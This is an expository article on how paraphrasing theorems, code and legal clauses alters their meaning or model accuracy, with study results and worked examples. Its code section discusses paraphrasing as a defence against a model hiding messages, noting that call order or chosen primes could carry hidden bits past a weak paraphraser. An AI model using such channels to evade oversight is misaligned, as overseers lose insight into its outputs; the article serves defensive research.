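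All seven false connectives added a converse that was not in the original theorem. One original states that if a divides both m and n, then a divides m + n. GPT-4o wrote that "a number divides the sum of two numbers exactly when it divides each", which is false because 2 divides 1 + 1 but not 1. Another original states that if s is a subset of t, and t is a subset of u, then s is a subset of u. Replacing "if" with "precisely when" adds the claim that whenever s is a subset of u, t lies between them, which is false for an arbitrary t. The instruction may have encouraged these errors, since phrases like "exactly when" suit only theorems that hold in both directions.

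Another error came from putting a theorem about divisibility in the passive. "Zero divides n" means that n is a multiple of zero, which is true only when n is itself zero. GPT-4o rewrote the theorem as "a natural number is divided by zero iff it is zero" ("iff" means "if and only if"). The new sentence is about calculating n ÷ 0, which is undefined, and all four models that Thomas and Thomas tested on it answered that it was false. The active and passive forms of a sentence mean the same in ordinary English, but in mathematics "a divides b" states a relation between two numbers, while "b is divided by a" describes a calculation.

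In the remaining type of error, the paraphraser leaves out the kind of object that the theorem is about. Lean requires a declared type for every variable, and the theorem |x|² = x² applied to ordered systems such as the real numbers. The rewording used the phrase "a number", which could mean the complex number i, but |i|² = 1 and i² = −1. In a similar case, the original theorem was about structures whose addition is commutative by definition. GPT-4o spelled out the definition as associativity, an identity element and inverses. It left out commutativity, the one property that made the theorem true, and added inverses, which the original did not require.

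A paraphraser given the surrounding text might avoid some of these omissions, but one given only a single lemma cannot recover a domain that the author specified elsewhere.

### Finding bad rewordings by counting wrong answers

Expert review of every rewording is expensive, so Thomas and Thomas devised an automatic audit. They ask several models to judge both the original and the reworded statement, and flag the rewording if most models pass the original but fail the rewording. With nine models, the threshold is six. They reason that different models have different weaknesses, so a sentence that most of them reject is probably wrong. The method requires the correct answer to the original, but not a separate one for the rewording. Each audit cost less than $10, and the method caught all seven false connectives.

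If each of nine models rejects a false rewording with probability q, the chance that at least six do so is

P(at least 6 of 9) = Σ (9 choose k) qᵏ(1 − q)⁹⁻ᵏ, for k = 6 to 9

On the known bad rewordings, the models' average q was about 0.875, for which the formula gives 98%. The formula multiplies the models' separate probabilities, which assumes that they err independently, but language models often make the same mistakes. Thomas and Thomas acknowledge this correlation but wrongly present the 98% as unaffected by it. Shared mistakes can also cause false alarms, since a correct but confusing rewording might mislead most of the panel.

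They also audited MathCheck, a published test of mathematical reasoning in which GPT-4-Turbo had reworded school-level word problems. At least three models on a panel of four flagged 4 of its 129 groups (3.1%). The counts below, calculated from the published percentages, show how many groups each model answered correctly in both wordings.

| Model | All 129 groups | 125 groups after removal |
|---|---|---|
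| Claude Sonnet | 123 (1st) | 123 (1st) |
| GPT-4o | 122 (2nd) | 119 (4th) |
| Claude Haiku | 121 (3rd) | 121 (2nd) |
| DeepSeek V3 | 120 (4th) | 120 (3rd) |

GPT-4o fell from second to fourth because it had given the expected answer to three of the four flagged rewordings, which the other models failed. One of these rewordings led most models to answer with the length of a throw, 1,200 feet, when the original question asked for the distance beyond a range, 200 feet. GPT-4o had therefore gained credit for matching the old answer key on questions whose meaning had changed. The four models were only one to three groups apart to begin with, so the change in ranking is little evidence of which is better at mathematics, but a 3% error rate among rewordings is enough to change comparisons between models of similar ability.

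Another flagged group shows how hard it can be to tell whether the rewording or the models caused an error. The original problem involved half an hour a day for seven days, and its answer was 10 × 0.5 × 7 = 35. The rewording gave the time as 30 minutes, and all four models computed 10 × 30 × 7 = 2,100. Thomas and Thomas classify this as a rewording that lost a unit. But half an hour is 30 minutes, so the rewording is at fault only if it no longer made clear that the 10 was an hourly rate. If it did make that clear, the models failed to convert minutes to hours.

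The audit detects only errors that change the models' answers. When Thomas and Thomas read 40 MathCheck groups by hand, they found problems in four that the audit had passed. In one, the original gave Alex's weight as 2 less than 4 times Grace's, or 498. The rewording was so convoluted that, taken literally, it gave 998, but the models still gave answers that matched the original key. In another, "four times as old as" had become "four times more than", which strictly means five times. The models apparently read it as intended, as many people would.

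In a controlled test, the audit flagged all eight deliberately false rewordings whose truth value differed from the original's, but missed one that turned a false statement into a different false statement. It would also miss a rewording that weakens a true theorem into a less useful true one, because its truth value would also match the original's.

### Faithful rewordings that still change the answer

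Having removed the flagged items, Thomas and Thomas measured reader sensitivity on the rest. They counted a theorem as flipped if a model accepted the original but rejected at least one rewording:

flip rate = theorems with at least one flipped answer / theorems answered correctly in the original wording

All nine models in the study accepted 43 of the theorems in their original wording. After paraphrasing, DeepSeek V3 no longer accepted 2 of those 43 (4.7%) and Claude Haiku 4.5 no longer accepted 18 (41.9%), with the other models in between. Because the models were compared on the same theorems, differences in theorem difficulty cannot explain the gap.

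These rates overstate the effect of a single paraphrase, because each theorem had about six rewordings and counted as flipped if any one of them failed. An operator normally paraphrases a text once. The models' accuracy over all wordings of these theorems was between 87% and 97%, so one randomly chosen rewording would lower the score by roughly 3 to 13 points, or slightly more if that average includes the originals, which were always correct.

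The rewordings that caused errors differed between models. GPT-4o accepted that every natural number divides zero but denied the equivalent statement that zero has every natural number as a divisor. It made no errors when a rewording swapped the two sides of a comparison, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 16.7% of those. GPT-4o failed 10% of the rewordings that unpacked a definition, a higher rate than Sonnet's. A paraphraser that avoids the rewordings one model gets wrong could therefore still cause errors in another.

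Some of the flips are debatable because Sonnet's second answer, though inconsistent with its first, was arguably better. Sonnet accepted that the square root of any real number is nonnegative, then rejected the same claim when it was reworded to begin with "0 is less than or equal to". Lean defines the square root of a negative number as 0, which makes the claim true for every real number. In most textbooks, a negative number has no real square root, so a careful reader could reject either wording. Sonnet also accepted and then rejected the claim that n modulo n is always zero. In Lean, this is true even for n = 0, where the usual definition would require dividing zero by zero.

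To rule out chance, Thomas and Thomas repeated the test with eight sampled answers per item and called a flip systematic if the model was right in at most a quarter of them. Most flips were systematic. On the theorems it knew, Haiku had a systematic flip rate of 35.4% and a total flip rate of 37.5%. Sonnet's rates were 10.6% and 12.8%, respectively. Rewording also made the models doubt true theorems more often than it made them believe false statements. Haiku flipped on 39.6% of the true theorems it knew, but wrongly accepted a rewording of only 14.6% of the false statements it had correctly rejected.

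The study is a small workshop paper, so its exact percentages deserve caution. The 95% interval for Haiku's 41.9% runs from 27% to 54%, and the models in the middle are too close to rank. The annotators agreed moderately, with a kappa of 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Thomas and Thomas describe a larger set of 103 theorems as an independent replication, but it includes the original 50. On that set, Haiku's rate barely changed, at 41.7%, while DeepSeek V3's doubled to 9.5%.

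The audit can also bias the flip rates in both directions. It removes a correct rewording if most models wrongly reject it, which hides a weakness they share. A false rewording stays in the set if only a few models reject it, and their correct rejections count as flips. The models without built-in reasoning also had only 20 tokens, a few words, for each answer, and models with room to reason might make fewer errors. On a harder set of 100 theorems, the two reasoning models were the most consistent of the nine, but reasoning gave no clear advantage on the easier set.

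A test in *MAGENTA* (Leang, Li and colleagues, September 2026) used newer models that reason before answering. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reworded the 30 problems of AIME 2026, an American school competition whose answers are whole numbers. OpenAI's Codex checked that each rewording kept the quantities, conditions and goal.

| Model | Original wording | Reworded | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon-375B | 27 of 30 (90.0%) | 26 of 30 (86.7%) | 1 problem (3.3 points) |
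| K2-Horizon-7B | 24 of 30 (80.0%) | 21 of 30 (70.0%) | 3 problems (10.0 points) |

When Leang and colleagues combined either model with Lean checks and repeated attempts, it solved all 30 problems in both wordings. The rewordings had evidently left the answers intact, which suggests that the losses came from the models' sensitivity to wording or from chance. Chance is a serious possibility with so few problems. Even if only three of the smaller model's answers changed, all three would change in the same direction by chance a quarter of the time. The experiment also reworded questions rather than answers, so a confusing rewording could mislead a model from the start. Paraphrasing a finished solution cannot do this.

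### Rewritten proofs and worked solutions

Measurements of rewritten solutions are scarcer. The closest is *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (Gui, Yang and Shi, 2026), in which two models, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, paraphrased theorems together with their proofs, either freely or as numbered steps. Seven other models then translated the originals and the paraphrases into Lean. Each of the 744 problems had five versions, so each model translated 3,720 texts. A translation was correct if Lean accepted it and a judge model found that its statement and proof matched the version the model was given.

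The translators' success varied with the style of the proof, and Gui and colleagues concluded that none of the seven was robust to paraphrasing. Moore and Shah (2025), in *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing*, had already found such sensitivity in two models that translated paraphrased theorem statements without proofs. Both results concern a demanding task, in which the model has to turn every step into code. They mostly measure how sensitive the translators are to paraphrasing, because Gui and colleagues' judge compared each translation with the paraphrase, not the original. If the paraphraser had weakened a theorem and the translator faithfully copied the weaker version, the translation could still count as correct.

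In a separate experiment, Gui and colleagues altered a number, a symbol or the justification of a step, and checked whether the Lean version reflected the change. In one example, a proof goes from 2x + 3 = 17 to 2x = 14, and they changed the 14 to 16. A faithful translator would keep the 16, exposing the error, rather than silently correct it to 14. Across 2,637 edits, the models mostly failed to follow changes in the proofs. A successful Lean translation is therefore weak evidence that the paraphrased proof was sound, because the translator may have repaired the paraphraser's error.

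With a strong paraphraser and careful instructions, the damage to proofs can be small. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes how MathArena, a platform for testing models on mathematics, graded solutions to the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first rewrote every proof in a standard format, with instructions to remove redundancies but preserve the mathematical content. The team checked by hand that it followed these instructions reliably. They published no scores for the original proofs, but GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the rewritten ones. The rewriting can therefore have lowered its score by at most about 2 points, unless Gemini also repaired faulty proofs or the human reviewers restored marks that the rewriting had lost. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the competition has only six problems.

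Rewriting a proof can even make its errors easier to find. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026), a model divided proofs into short modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument in ordinary language. A model then checked each module separately. On 16 research-level proofs with 24 known errors, a single run found 66% of the errors, compared with 54% when a model checked the original text. That is about three more errors, with nearly the same share of false alarms.

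In one of their examples, a proof established that a set cannot contain both a number and its negative, but later treated this as if all nonzero members of the set had the same sign. The set {1, −2} meets the first condition but not the second. The checking model noticed the difference because the format puts the premise beside the step that uses it. A paraphraser that only smooths the prose might hide this kind of error.

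Barkallah and colleagues also had a model compare each rewritten proof with the original and repair discrepancies. Results on competition problems were worse without this comparison, but still better than when the original proofs were checked directly. *Does My Embedding Reflect That A = B?* (2026) separates research-level theorems into assumptions and conclusions before a model rephrases them, which is meant to make the model less likely to change the mathematics.

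Checking that two statements have the same meaning is difficult. *Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) added a separate model to verify rewrites because its rewriter sometimes changed a question's meaning despite instructions to keep it. Meaning can also change when both versions are formal code. In *TaoBench*, Taylor, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite 150 formal statements using only standard Mathlib definitions, with repeated attempts where needed. Thirty statements needed at least one correction. The failed attempts produced 154 failures of the equivalence check and 79 compilation errors, so code that compiled often differed in meaning from the original.

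A Lean proof that an original and its rewording imply each other doesn't guarantee that they mean the same thing. For example, "there are infinitely many primes" and "the square root of 2 is irrational" are both true, so each logically implies the other, and a prover can establish the second without using the first. *SemantEq* (2026) found that when the only requirement was a proof that compiled, a model proved both directions for about two in five pairs of statements that differed in meaning. A stricter audit, which allowed only specified kinds of steps, accepted none of the 104 non-equivalent pairs. But it certified only 330 of the 407 equivalent pairs, so relying on it would mean rejecting about one faithful rewording in five.

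## Rewriting program code

Code is easier to check than a proof in that a developer can run the original and rewritten versions on the same inputs and compare the results. But a computer executes code exactly as written, so a program with one wrong name may crash, or keep running and do something different, whereas a person can often work out what a badly reworded sentence meant.

### What the computer ignores

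Part of every source file is there only for human readers, and a paraphraser can change that part without affecting what the program does.

| Part of the code | Does behaviour depend on it? | Example or exception |
|---|---|---|
| Comments | Almost never | A few comments are instructions to tools, such as one that sets the file's character encoding |
| Names used inside one function | No | The new name must not clash with another one |
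| Names that other files use | Yes | Renaming a function breaks every file that calls it |
| Spacing and line breaks | Depends on the language | In Python, indentation decides which lines belong to a loop |
| Order of calls | Often | A program has to open a file before it reads it |
| Constants and types | Yes | 7 divided by 2 gives 3 in some languages if both are whole numbers |
| Error handling | Yes | The calling code may wait for one particular error |

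Much of the harmless rewriting needs no language model. A formatter puts spacing and line breaks into one standard form by fixed rules. A syntax-tree normaliser parses the code into a tree of operations, drops the comments, renames local variables in order of appearance (v1, v2 and so on) and prints the tree in a standard layout. Two files that differ only in comments, layout and local names come out identical, so the normaliser removes any information hidden in those places.

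Fixed rules can also handle larger changes. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that renames identifiers and reorders definitions across whole repositories, built to test coding agents on unfamiliar-looking code. The tool collects names from the syntax trees, leaves out those that belong to Python or outside libraries, and replaces the rest consistently. If "QuerySet" becomes "LedgerSuite", for instance, "Query" becomes "Ledger" in other names too. To reorder the code, the tool works out which definitions must come after others and picks a random order that meets those constraints. Chen and colleagues still ran each reordered repository's tests and discarded any version that broke something.

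Code rewritten by fixed rules needs checking because the rules can fail on unusual programs. A Python program can build a function's name as text while running and then look the function up, and a renaming tool may miss that name. A tool might also turn a "for" loop into a "while" loop and put the step that advances the counter at the end. If the original loop sometimes skips to its next round early, the new one may skip that step and never finish.

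A language model is needed for changes that depend on the code's purpose, such as rewording a comment instead of deleting it, choosing names that describe what variables are for, replacing one algorithm with another, and judging whether two calls can be swapped.

### One function rewritten three ways

The invented function below closes a customer's account and refunds what is left of the deposit. Staff can set the refund themselves.

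```python
def close_account(account, refund=None):
    # Work out the refund unless staff have set one.
    if refund is None:
        total = sum(account.charges)
        refund = account.deposit - total
    if refund < 0:
        raise ValueError("charges exceed deposit")
    pay(account, refund)
    account.close()
    return refund
```

A safe rewrite changes the comment and the name of the local variable "total":

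```python
def close_account(account, refund=None):
    # Staff can fix the refund. Otherwise, calculate it.
    if refund is None:
        charged = sum(account.charges)
        refund = account.deposit - charged
    if refund < 0:
        raise ValueError("charges exceed deposit")
    pay(account, refund)
    account.close()
    return refund
```

If the paraphraser renamed "refund", any call from other code that uses "refund=25" would fail, even though the name looks just as local.

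The second rewrite swaps two calls:

```python
    account.close()
    pay(account, refund)
```

The rewrite closes the account before calling "pay", so if "pay" rejects closed accounts, no customer gets a refund. Even if "pay" accepts them, the order matters when a payment fails, because the original leaves the account open so that staff can try again, while the rewrite has already closed it. A unit test could easily miss this because developers often replace functions such as "pay" with harmless stand-ins during testing, and "close_account" returns the same value in either order.

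The third rewrite shortens a condition:

```python
    if not refund:
```

Python treats "None" and 0 as false, so the rewrite recalculates the refund even when staff have deliberately set it to 0. Suppose the deposit is 100, the charges are 30, and the test suite runs the function once with no refund set and once with a refund of 25. Both versions return 70 and then 25, so the rewrite passes. But with a refund of 0, the original returns 0 and the rewrite returns 70.

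### Choices that a weak paraphraser can't safely change

To know whether "pay" and "close" can be swapped, a paraphraser has to read both functions, everything they call, and any other program that might read the account between the two calls. Roger and Greenblatt noted that this can require a deep understanding of the codebase. A weak paraphraser that suspects the order hides a message must therefore either keep the order, which preserves the message, or risk breaking the code. Four independent calls have 24 possible orders, enough to encode about 4.6 bits. That is more than Roger and Greenblatt's best defence let through in a kilobyte of prose.

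A paraphraser may be unable to replace some constants even if it understands the code perfectly. For example, a source model might hide data in its choice of a large prime number for encryption, and the paraphraser might recognise the risk but be unable to generate another suitable prime. Roger and Greenblatt's penalty on hard-to-paraphrase text could be applied to code by requiring primes from a common cryptographic library, or by enforcing coding standards that limit optional choices such as call order. Someone would still have to establish which calls are independent before a rule could fix their order.

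Their guess that paraphrasing might barely reduce programming performance seems to conflict with a warning in the same paper that code may be harder to paraphrase than the texts they tried. Both could be right if a strong model's insight is in the plan and the source code is the part that is hard to paraphrase. Later measurements support the warning for source code.

### How often models change what the code does

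The closest measurements come from refactoring, which restructures code without changing its behaviour. Refactoring usually aims to make code simpler or faster, so it may be riskier than plain rewording.

In *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, Dristi and Dwyer (2026) gave six models 364 short Python programs and asked for a simpler version and a faster version of each. They told the models to return the original if they could not change it safely. They then ran each original and its rewrite on 1,000 or 2,000 generated inputs and counted the rewrite as a failure if any output differed.

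The share of rewrites that changed behaviour ranged from 19% for GPT-4o to 35% for Codestral. It was about 26% for both simplification and optimisation, although simplification should need less restructuring. The lowest rate for any model and task was 8.5%, when GPT-4o simplified the short functions in HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. This result is probably the closest to ordinary paraphrasing. These rates exclude 830 of the 4,368 rewrites, which did not compile or ran out of time, so an operator who needed working code every time might see more failures.

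These models are old by now, but newer ones still make such errors. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *FrontierRefactor*, asked current coding agents to speed up 60 pieces of software, from small routines to whole repositories, without changing their visible behaviour. Six models each tried every task three times. GPT-6 Astra preserved behaviour in 79.4% of its runs, Claude Opus 5 in 78.9% and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in 80.0%. Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate, 57.2%.

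Agents preserved behaviour much more often when they edited the code in its original language (86.5% of runs) than when they translated it into another language (65.0% for modules and 32.6% for the larger packages). An operator might like translation because it would erase almost every choice of wording in the source, but these figures suggest that it would also break much working code.

Many of the failures were narrow. In one task, an agent rewrote code for handling network addresses and passed 1,564 of 1,567 checks, failing only on obscure rules about address ranges. A user who never needed those rules would notice no difference. Wang and colleagues gave no partial credit, which is the right standard for a program that someone depends on.

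Repeating a refactoring request doesn't reliably fix failures. In *From Human to Machine Refactoring* (2026), GPT-4o refactored a set of Python classes ten times, and on average 84% of the results passed all their tests. At least one of the ten attempts passed for only 89% of the classes, so most failures came from the same difficult classes each time. *RefactorAssist* (2026) found a similar pass rate for GPT-4o, 80.8%, the best of the models it compared. Adding examples to the prompt didn't consistently improve results, and single methods were no safer to refactor than whole classes.

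### What the checks can catch

A unit test runs the code on an input that a developer chose and compares the result with a known answer. Differential testing runs the original and the rewrite on many generated inputs and looks for disagreements, so it needs no answer key. If a fault affects a fraction f of inputs, the chance that n random inputs reveal it is

P(found) = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a fault affects one input in a thousand, three random tests have about a 0.3% chance of finding it and 2,000 have about an 86% chance. Real test suites do better because developers target likely trouble spots. Even so, 202 (22%) of the 933 behaviour-changing rewrites that Dristi and Dwyer found passed every existing test. If the rewrites that matched the original on all generated inputs also passed, about 7% of the rewrites that passed were wrong. Having more tests was not enough to solve the problem, since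 the tests missed about 22% of the faulty rewrites both in a dataset with about 21 tests per problem and in one with three.

Differential testing also reveals when a paraphraser has repaired a bug, because the original and the paraphrase then behave differently. This helps an overseer who wants to know what the source model wrote. But the comparison has to cover all the behavior that matters. In the account example, comparing returned values would not reveal the swapped calls. Wang and colleagues also compared errors, printed output and exit codes. These checks would catch more differences, but they would reveal a missing payment only if the test recorded payments.

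Rewritten code can behave the same as the original but run slower, so speed has to be measured separately. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, agents were trying to make code faster, but 208 of the 774 results that preserved behaviour ran slower than the original. One image-reading program became about thirty times slower.

Equivalence checking tries to prove that two programs agree on every input. No method can decide this for every pair of programs, but a limited version is easy to run. A developer can run both files through the same syntax-tree normaliser and compare the results. If they match, the paraphraser changed only comments, layout and local names. This test would accept the safe rewrite of "close_account" and reject the two faulty ones. It would also reject many harmless changes, such as a reordering that preserves the program's behaviour, much as the strict audit of Lean proofs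 rejected some faithful rewordings of theorems.

Weaker checks can give false comfort:

- **Compiling the code.** In *Refactoring with LLMs* (2025), GPT-4o-mini's rewrites compiled more often than DeepSeek's, but those that compiled tended to contain more errors of meaning.
- **Looking for missing parts.** *REFINE* (2026) checked whether rewrites by GPT-5.5 and other models kept features such as public function names and error handling. Most did, but this does not prove that the code behaves the same. The most common warning sign was the loss of important assertions, which stop a program when something has gone wrong. Tests of normal operation are unlikely to notice that an assertion is gone.
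- **Asking another model.** In *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged the same refactorings five times. It approved one harmful renaming of a method every time, and it repeatedly failed to recognise five rewrites that would not compile.

### Correct rewrites that models read less well

Reader sensitivity affects code too, and no test of the code will reveal it.

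Names matter most when the task is to explain what code is for. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) replaced names with uninformative or misleading ones and asked models to summarise the code. GPT-4o graded the summaries out of 100.

| Model | Classes from ordinary software, before and after | Programming-contest solutions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.3 → 58.7 | 73.4 → 70.1 |
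| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 87.2 → 72.1 | 87.7 → 82.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 87.7 → 76.7 | 83.6 → 78.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.2 → 66.4 | 77.5 → 78.2 |

GPT-4o recognised one class as a Minesweeper game when it had the original names, but without them it described grid updates line by line and never mentioned the game. Removing the names reduced performance less on contest solutions because they mostly use one- or two-letter names already.

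Renaming also lowered accuracy when models had to predict a program's output, a task for which names should be irrelevant. DeepSeek V3's accuracy on complex classes fell from 90.0% to 85.5% with plain placeholders such as "var1", and to 69.3% with strings of near-identical characters. Memorization partly explains the drop. When Le and colleagues gave the models new inputs for 96 published contest programs, GPT-4o answered with the output for the old input 13 times when the names were familiar, but only two to five times after renaming. Familiar names apparently helped it recall an answer it had seen in training.

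Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, found that newer models differ widely. After names in contest programs were changed to random letters, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 97.1% to 98.5%, while Gemini-3's fell from 100% to 68.1%. Swapping the branches of an if-statement, and reversing the condition to match, lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy by 19 points and Gemini-3's by 29.

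Their largest reported drops, about 70 points, followed loop unrolling, which means writing out the last iterations separately. That figure may be inflated, because many programs contain no suitable loop, and if those count as failures, even a model that made no mistakes would get a low score. The two models scored almost the same on unrolled programs, 29.0% and 29.6%, as one would expect if both had reached the maximum possible score.

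The repository experiment by Chen and colleagues gives the best indication of how much renaming would hurt performance in practice, because its replacement names were plausible words. Four coding agents had to fix known bugs in popular public repositories. When the researchers changed names in the code, reordered and partly rewrote it, and reworded the bug descriptions, the agents' success rates fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. Renaming caused the largest drop. On tasks published after the models' release, the same changes did not lower the success rate, but the agents needed more work to finish.

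Much of the loss on the older tasks therefore probably occurred because the new names no longer triggered memorised knowledge. A company that paraphrases its own unpublished code should expect a smaller drop in accuracy and a higher bill. In the bug-fixing experiment, the agents used more than 80% of their additional actions to search and explore the repository.

### What a maintainer loses

People also have more trouble with unfamiliar code. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) reports an earlier experiment in which 50 computer science undergraduates predicted the output of short functions. They were right 40.5% of the time with the original code, 38.7% with uninformative names, 34.2% when the order of execution was harder to follow, and 31.1% with both changes. Renaming seemed to hurt beginners most, lowering their accuracy from 34.2% to 26.7%, although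 the groups were small. These changes were deliberately unhelpful, and a good paraphraser would choose clearer names.

Predicting the output of a short function is only a small part of maintenance, however. A maintainer also needs to know why the code is written as it is. A comment such as "Pay first, because the bank rejects closed accounts" would stop a later developer from making the faulty swap in "close_account". A normaliser that deletes comments removes that warning, and the tests still pass. New names may no longer match the documentation or old error logs. If a paraphraser rewrites a whole file whenever the source model changes one line, the version history marks hundreds of lines as changed, and a reviewer can't easily find the one that matters.

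### Plans, commit messages and bug reports

Prose about code can be reworded more safely than code itself, if the paraphraser copies exact names, file paths and error messages. If "KeyError: 'user_id'" becomes "an error about a missing user ID", a developer who searches the code or the logs for the new phrase will find nothing. In a plan, the order of steps can matter as much as the order of calls in a program.

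In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 reword 381 bug reports and feature requests in the casual style of real users while keeping code, error messages and file paths. Changing the style alone had only small effects, which varied across the seven coding models tested. Requests as short and sparse as those of real users lowered the success rate by 6.4 percentage points on average. In bug reports, stating what the software should do instead raised the success rate by about 8 points, while steps for reproducing the bug and details of the user's system made no measurable difference. A context-aware paraphraser that trims a bug report should therefore keep the desired behaviour, even when it seems obvious from the fault described.

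## Rewriting legal wording

A bug report still works after rewording because its readers only want to know what went wrong. In a contract or statute, the wording itself creates the duty, and nobody can run two versions on the same inputs to check that they behave alike. Roger and Greenblatt guessed, without testing it, that paraphrasing would barely reduce performance in law. That may be right for a memo advising a client that a claim is out of time, but it is much less plausible for a clause that two companies are about to sign.

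### Words that only look interchangeable

Changing "the tenant must repair the roof" to "the tenant may repair the roof" turns a duty into a permission. "Shall" usually means "must" in a contract, but some drafters also use it for plain statements about the future, so a paraphraser has to work out which meaning applies before replacing it. Errors in AI paraphrases may tend to weaken obligations. *The Deontic Gap* (2026) found that AI-generated text used fewer words of obligation, such as "must" and "should", than human writing in every comparison, though none involved legal paraphrases.

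A word can also have a special meaning in a contract or statute. *JUDGEBERT* (Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Quebec, where an "automobile" is moved by mechanical force but a "vehicle" can also be moved by human force. A paraphraser that treated the two as synonyms could extend a car insurance policy to bicycles.

Small differences in wording can change who a legal rule covers. A grant for schools that are small and rural covers fewer schools than one for schools that are small or rural. "More than 30 days" excludes the thirtieth day, and "at least 30 days" includes it. A proviso, a condition attached to a rule and often introduced by "provided that", can look like an afterthought but remove a right in the case at issue.

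Courts have settled the meaning of some phrases. In English contract law, "time is of the essence" generally lets one party end the contract if the other misses the deadline. Paraphrasing it as "prompt delivery is very important" keeps the everyday meaning but probably removes that right.

The meaning of other words is open to argument, and a paraphraser can settle it by accident. In the American case *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.*, the parties disagreed about whether installing an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping". A judge asked a language model for the word's ordinary meaning. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) criticises this approach because it assumes that there is one correct answer. If a paraphraser had earlier changed "landscaping" to "gardening" in the policy, it would have largely decided the dispute without anyone noticing that the meaning was disputable.

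### One clause with four changes

In this invented clause, bold type marks the words that the paraphrase will change:

> The Supplier **shall** replace a **Defective Unit** within 10 days **after receiving** the Customer's written notice, unless the Customer has opened **and** altered the unit.

Elsewhere, the contract defines a Defective Unit as one that fails the test in Schedule 2 within a year of delivery. A fluent paraphrase might read:

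> If a unit is **faulty**, the Supplier **may** replace it within 10 days **of** the Customer's written notice, provided that the Customer has not opened **or** altered it.

| Original | Paraphrase | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| shall | may | The Supplier can refuse to replace the unit. |
| Defective Unit | faulty | The clause now reaches a unit that breaks in its third year, and may miss one that fails the test but seems to work. |
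| after receiving | of | The 10 days may start from the date on the notice. If the post takes four days, the Supplier has six left. |
| opened and altered | opened or altered | Opening the unit is enough to lose the replacement. |

Suppose the Customer opens a unit to read its serial number without altering anything, and the unit fails the test three months after delivery. Under the original, the Supplier must replace it. Under the paraphrase, the Customer has no claim, both because the Supplier has a choice and because the exception now applies.

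Changing "unless" to "provided that … not" was harmless in itself, but it made the last error more likely. "Has not opened and altered it" sounds wrong in English, so a writer who is smoothing the sentence reaches for "or". A faithful version needs a slightly clumsy "both":

> The Supplier must replace a Defective Unit no later than 10 days after the Customer's written notice reaches the Supplier. This does not apply if the Customer has both opened and altered the unit.

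### What the whole contract would add

A paraphraser given the whole contract can find the definition of "Defective Unit" and keep the term. It can also check whether a clause on notices fixes the day a notice takes effect, and use the same word for the same thing throughout. But the clause alone was enough to avoid changing "shall" to "may" or "and" to "or", since the original words were in it.

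Giving the paraphraser the contract can also lead to new mistakes. It might replace "Defective Unit" with the full definition to help the reader. The clause would be correct at first, but if the parties later amended the definition from one year to two, the clause would still give one year. The paraphraser might also treat "opened and altered" as a slip because another clause has "opened or altered", and make the two match, even though the parties may have negotiated the difference.

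A contract's effect depends partly on law outside its text. A statute may override a term, and courts in different countries may interpret the same standard phrase differently.

### What annotators found in simplified texts

No study appears to have directly measured how paraphrasing for safety affects legal text. In the closest studies, models simplified or explained legal text and law students checked the results.

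Beauchemin and colleagues collected 297 passages of one to five sentences from Quebec insurance forms, and GPT-4-turbo simplified them without seeing the rest of the document. Five law students, who did not have the rest either, rated how well each version kept the legal meaning. They placed it in a bracket (7 to 10 for accurate, 2 to 6 for imprecise, 1 for plainly wrong) and then took off a point for each error. There were four types:

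- **Hallucination:** the new text adds a fact, such as cover for a risk that the policy does not mention.
- **Omission:** an essential fact disappears, such as the maximum payout.
- **Inconsistency:** the new text alternates between two words for one legal term.
- **Confusion:** the new text contradicts the source, for example about when the customer has to report a claim.

Baral (2026) reanalysed these ratings in *LexFlip* and describes omission as the most frequent error. Three of the students gave an average score of 7.6 and the other two gave 4.3, for an overall average of about 6.3, just below the "accurate" bracket. On 63% of the passages, the highest and lowest scores were at least six points apart. Trained readers often could not agree on whether the meaning had survived, so the average is a poor estimate of how many simplifications were safe.

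The scale also gives little weight to single errors. A simplification that seemed accurate but left out the maximum payout could still score 9. A version that changed "automobile" to "vehicle" every time would not count as inconsistent, even though the words have different meanings in Quebec law, so a student would have to catch the change as another type of error.

*From Benchmarking to Reasoning* (Le, 2026) gives error counts by type. Four models each explained 60 articles of Vietnamese law to a layperson, twice per article, and law students marked the errors in the 480 explanations. Each column below covers 120 explanations.

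| Error | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Grok-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core condition, right or duty left out | 31 | 28 | 21 | 0 |
| Exception or limit left out | 22 | 19 | 23 | 21 |
| Invented information | 11 | 23 | 9 | 28 |
| Legal term misinterpreted | 23 | 41 | 34 | 0 |
| Critical nuance lost by simplifying | 48 | 22 | 3 | 0 |
| Contradiction within the explanation | 0 | 11 | 9 | 0 |

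The models made a further 167 errors in the practical examples that Le had asked for, which an ordinary paraphraser would not write.

The exceptions row is the most useful because all four models left out exceptions at nearly the same rate, even Grok-1, which never left out a core element. The other rows vary widely between models. The exceptions row totals 85, so up to 18% of the explanations were missing an exception. Le chose articles with many exceptions and conditions, so the figure would probably be lower for a typical article.

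The overall scores did not reflect many of the errors. Claude 3 Opus had the highest accuracy rating, 4.71 out of 5, but also made the most errors, 196. Le attributes this to the model handling the simple parts of each article well and failing on the hardest parts.

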